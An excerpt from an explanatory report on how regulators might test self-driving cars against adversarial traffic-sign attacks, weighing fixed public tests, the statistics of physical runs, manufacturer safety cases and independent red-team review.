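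In its comments on the draft global rules, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) similarly argues that comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warns that a safety case without independent review could become a "documentation exercise". Independent review matters especially in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government mostly investigates after sale. In the organisation's 2024 survey of 2,130 adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars and another 20% somewhat supported it. The question was about detecting vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would, so the result doesn't show support for tests against attackers.

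Fixed tests go out of date, though. Three of the four cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues examined would have passed a test based on the older attacks, which hide traffic signs. That test would not have covered the newer attacks, which fake signs and worked on two commercial cars in nearly every run. Manufacturers could also train their networks on the published patches and pass the test without making the networks more robust to new patches. Several defences have similarly withstood the attacks their designers tried but failed against stronger ones.

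Physical tests also give limited statistical evidence. If a car completes 300 independent runs without a failure, an authority can be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such runs. Repeated runs past the same patch in similar light are not independent, so they would give weaker evidence.

A manufacturer can update a safety case more quickly. It knows which sensors and software the car uses and can test the attacks most likely to affect them. It can also explain why two channels should not fail together, which a short road test can't establish. But the manufacturer writes the argument itself and has a commercial reason to treat testing against weak attacks as sufficient. A reviewer who sees only documents may not notice what the argument leaves out.

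The evidence favours combining the two approaches. A small set of public tests could set a minimum standard, and an independent team with access to the software could design new attacks for each car. The team would attack the whole car in closed-loop tests, with its fallback and sensor comparisons switched on, and try to make several channels fail at once. The results would go into the safety case, and the authority could require new tests after a major software update.

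Regulators will have chances to add such requirements. China's representative told the UN working party that its national rules would build on the global text with more detailed provisions. Guidance on interpreting the two UN texts could be ready for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the next proposals to amend the texts are due by January 2028, with final drafts due a year later.
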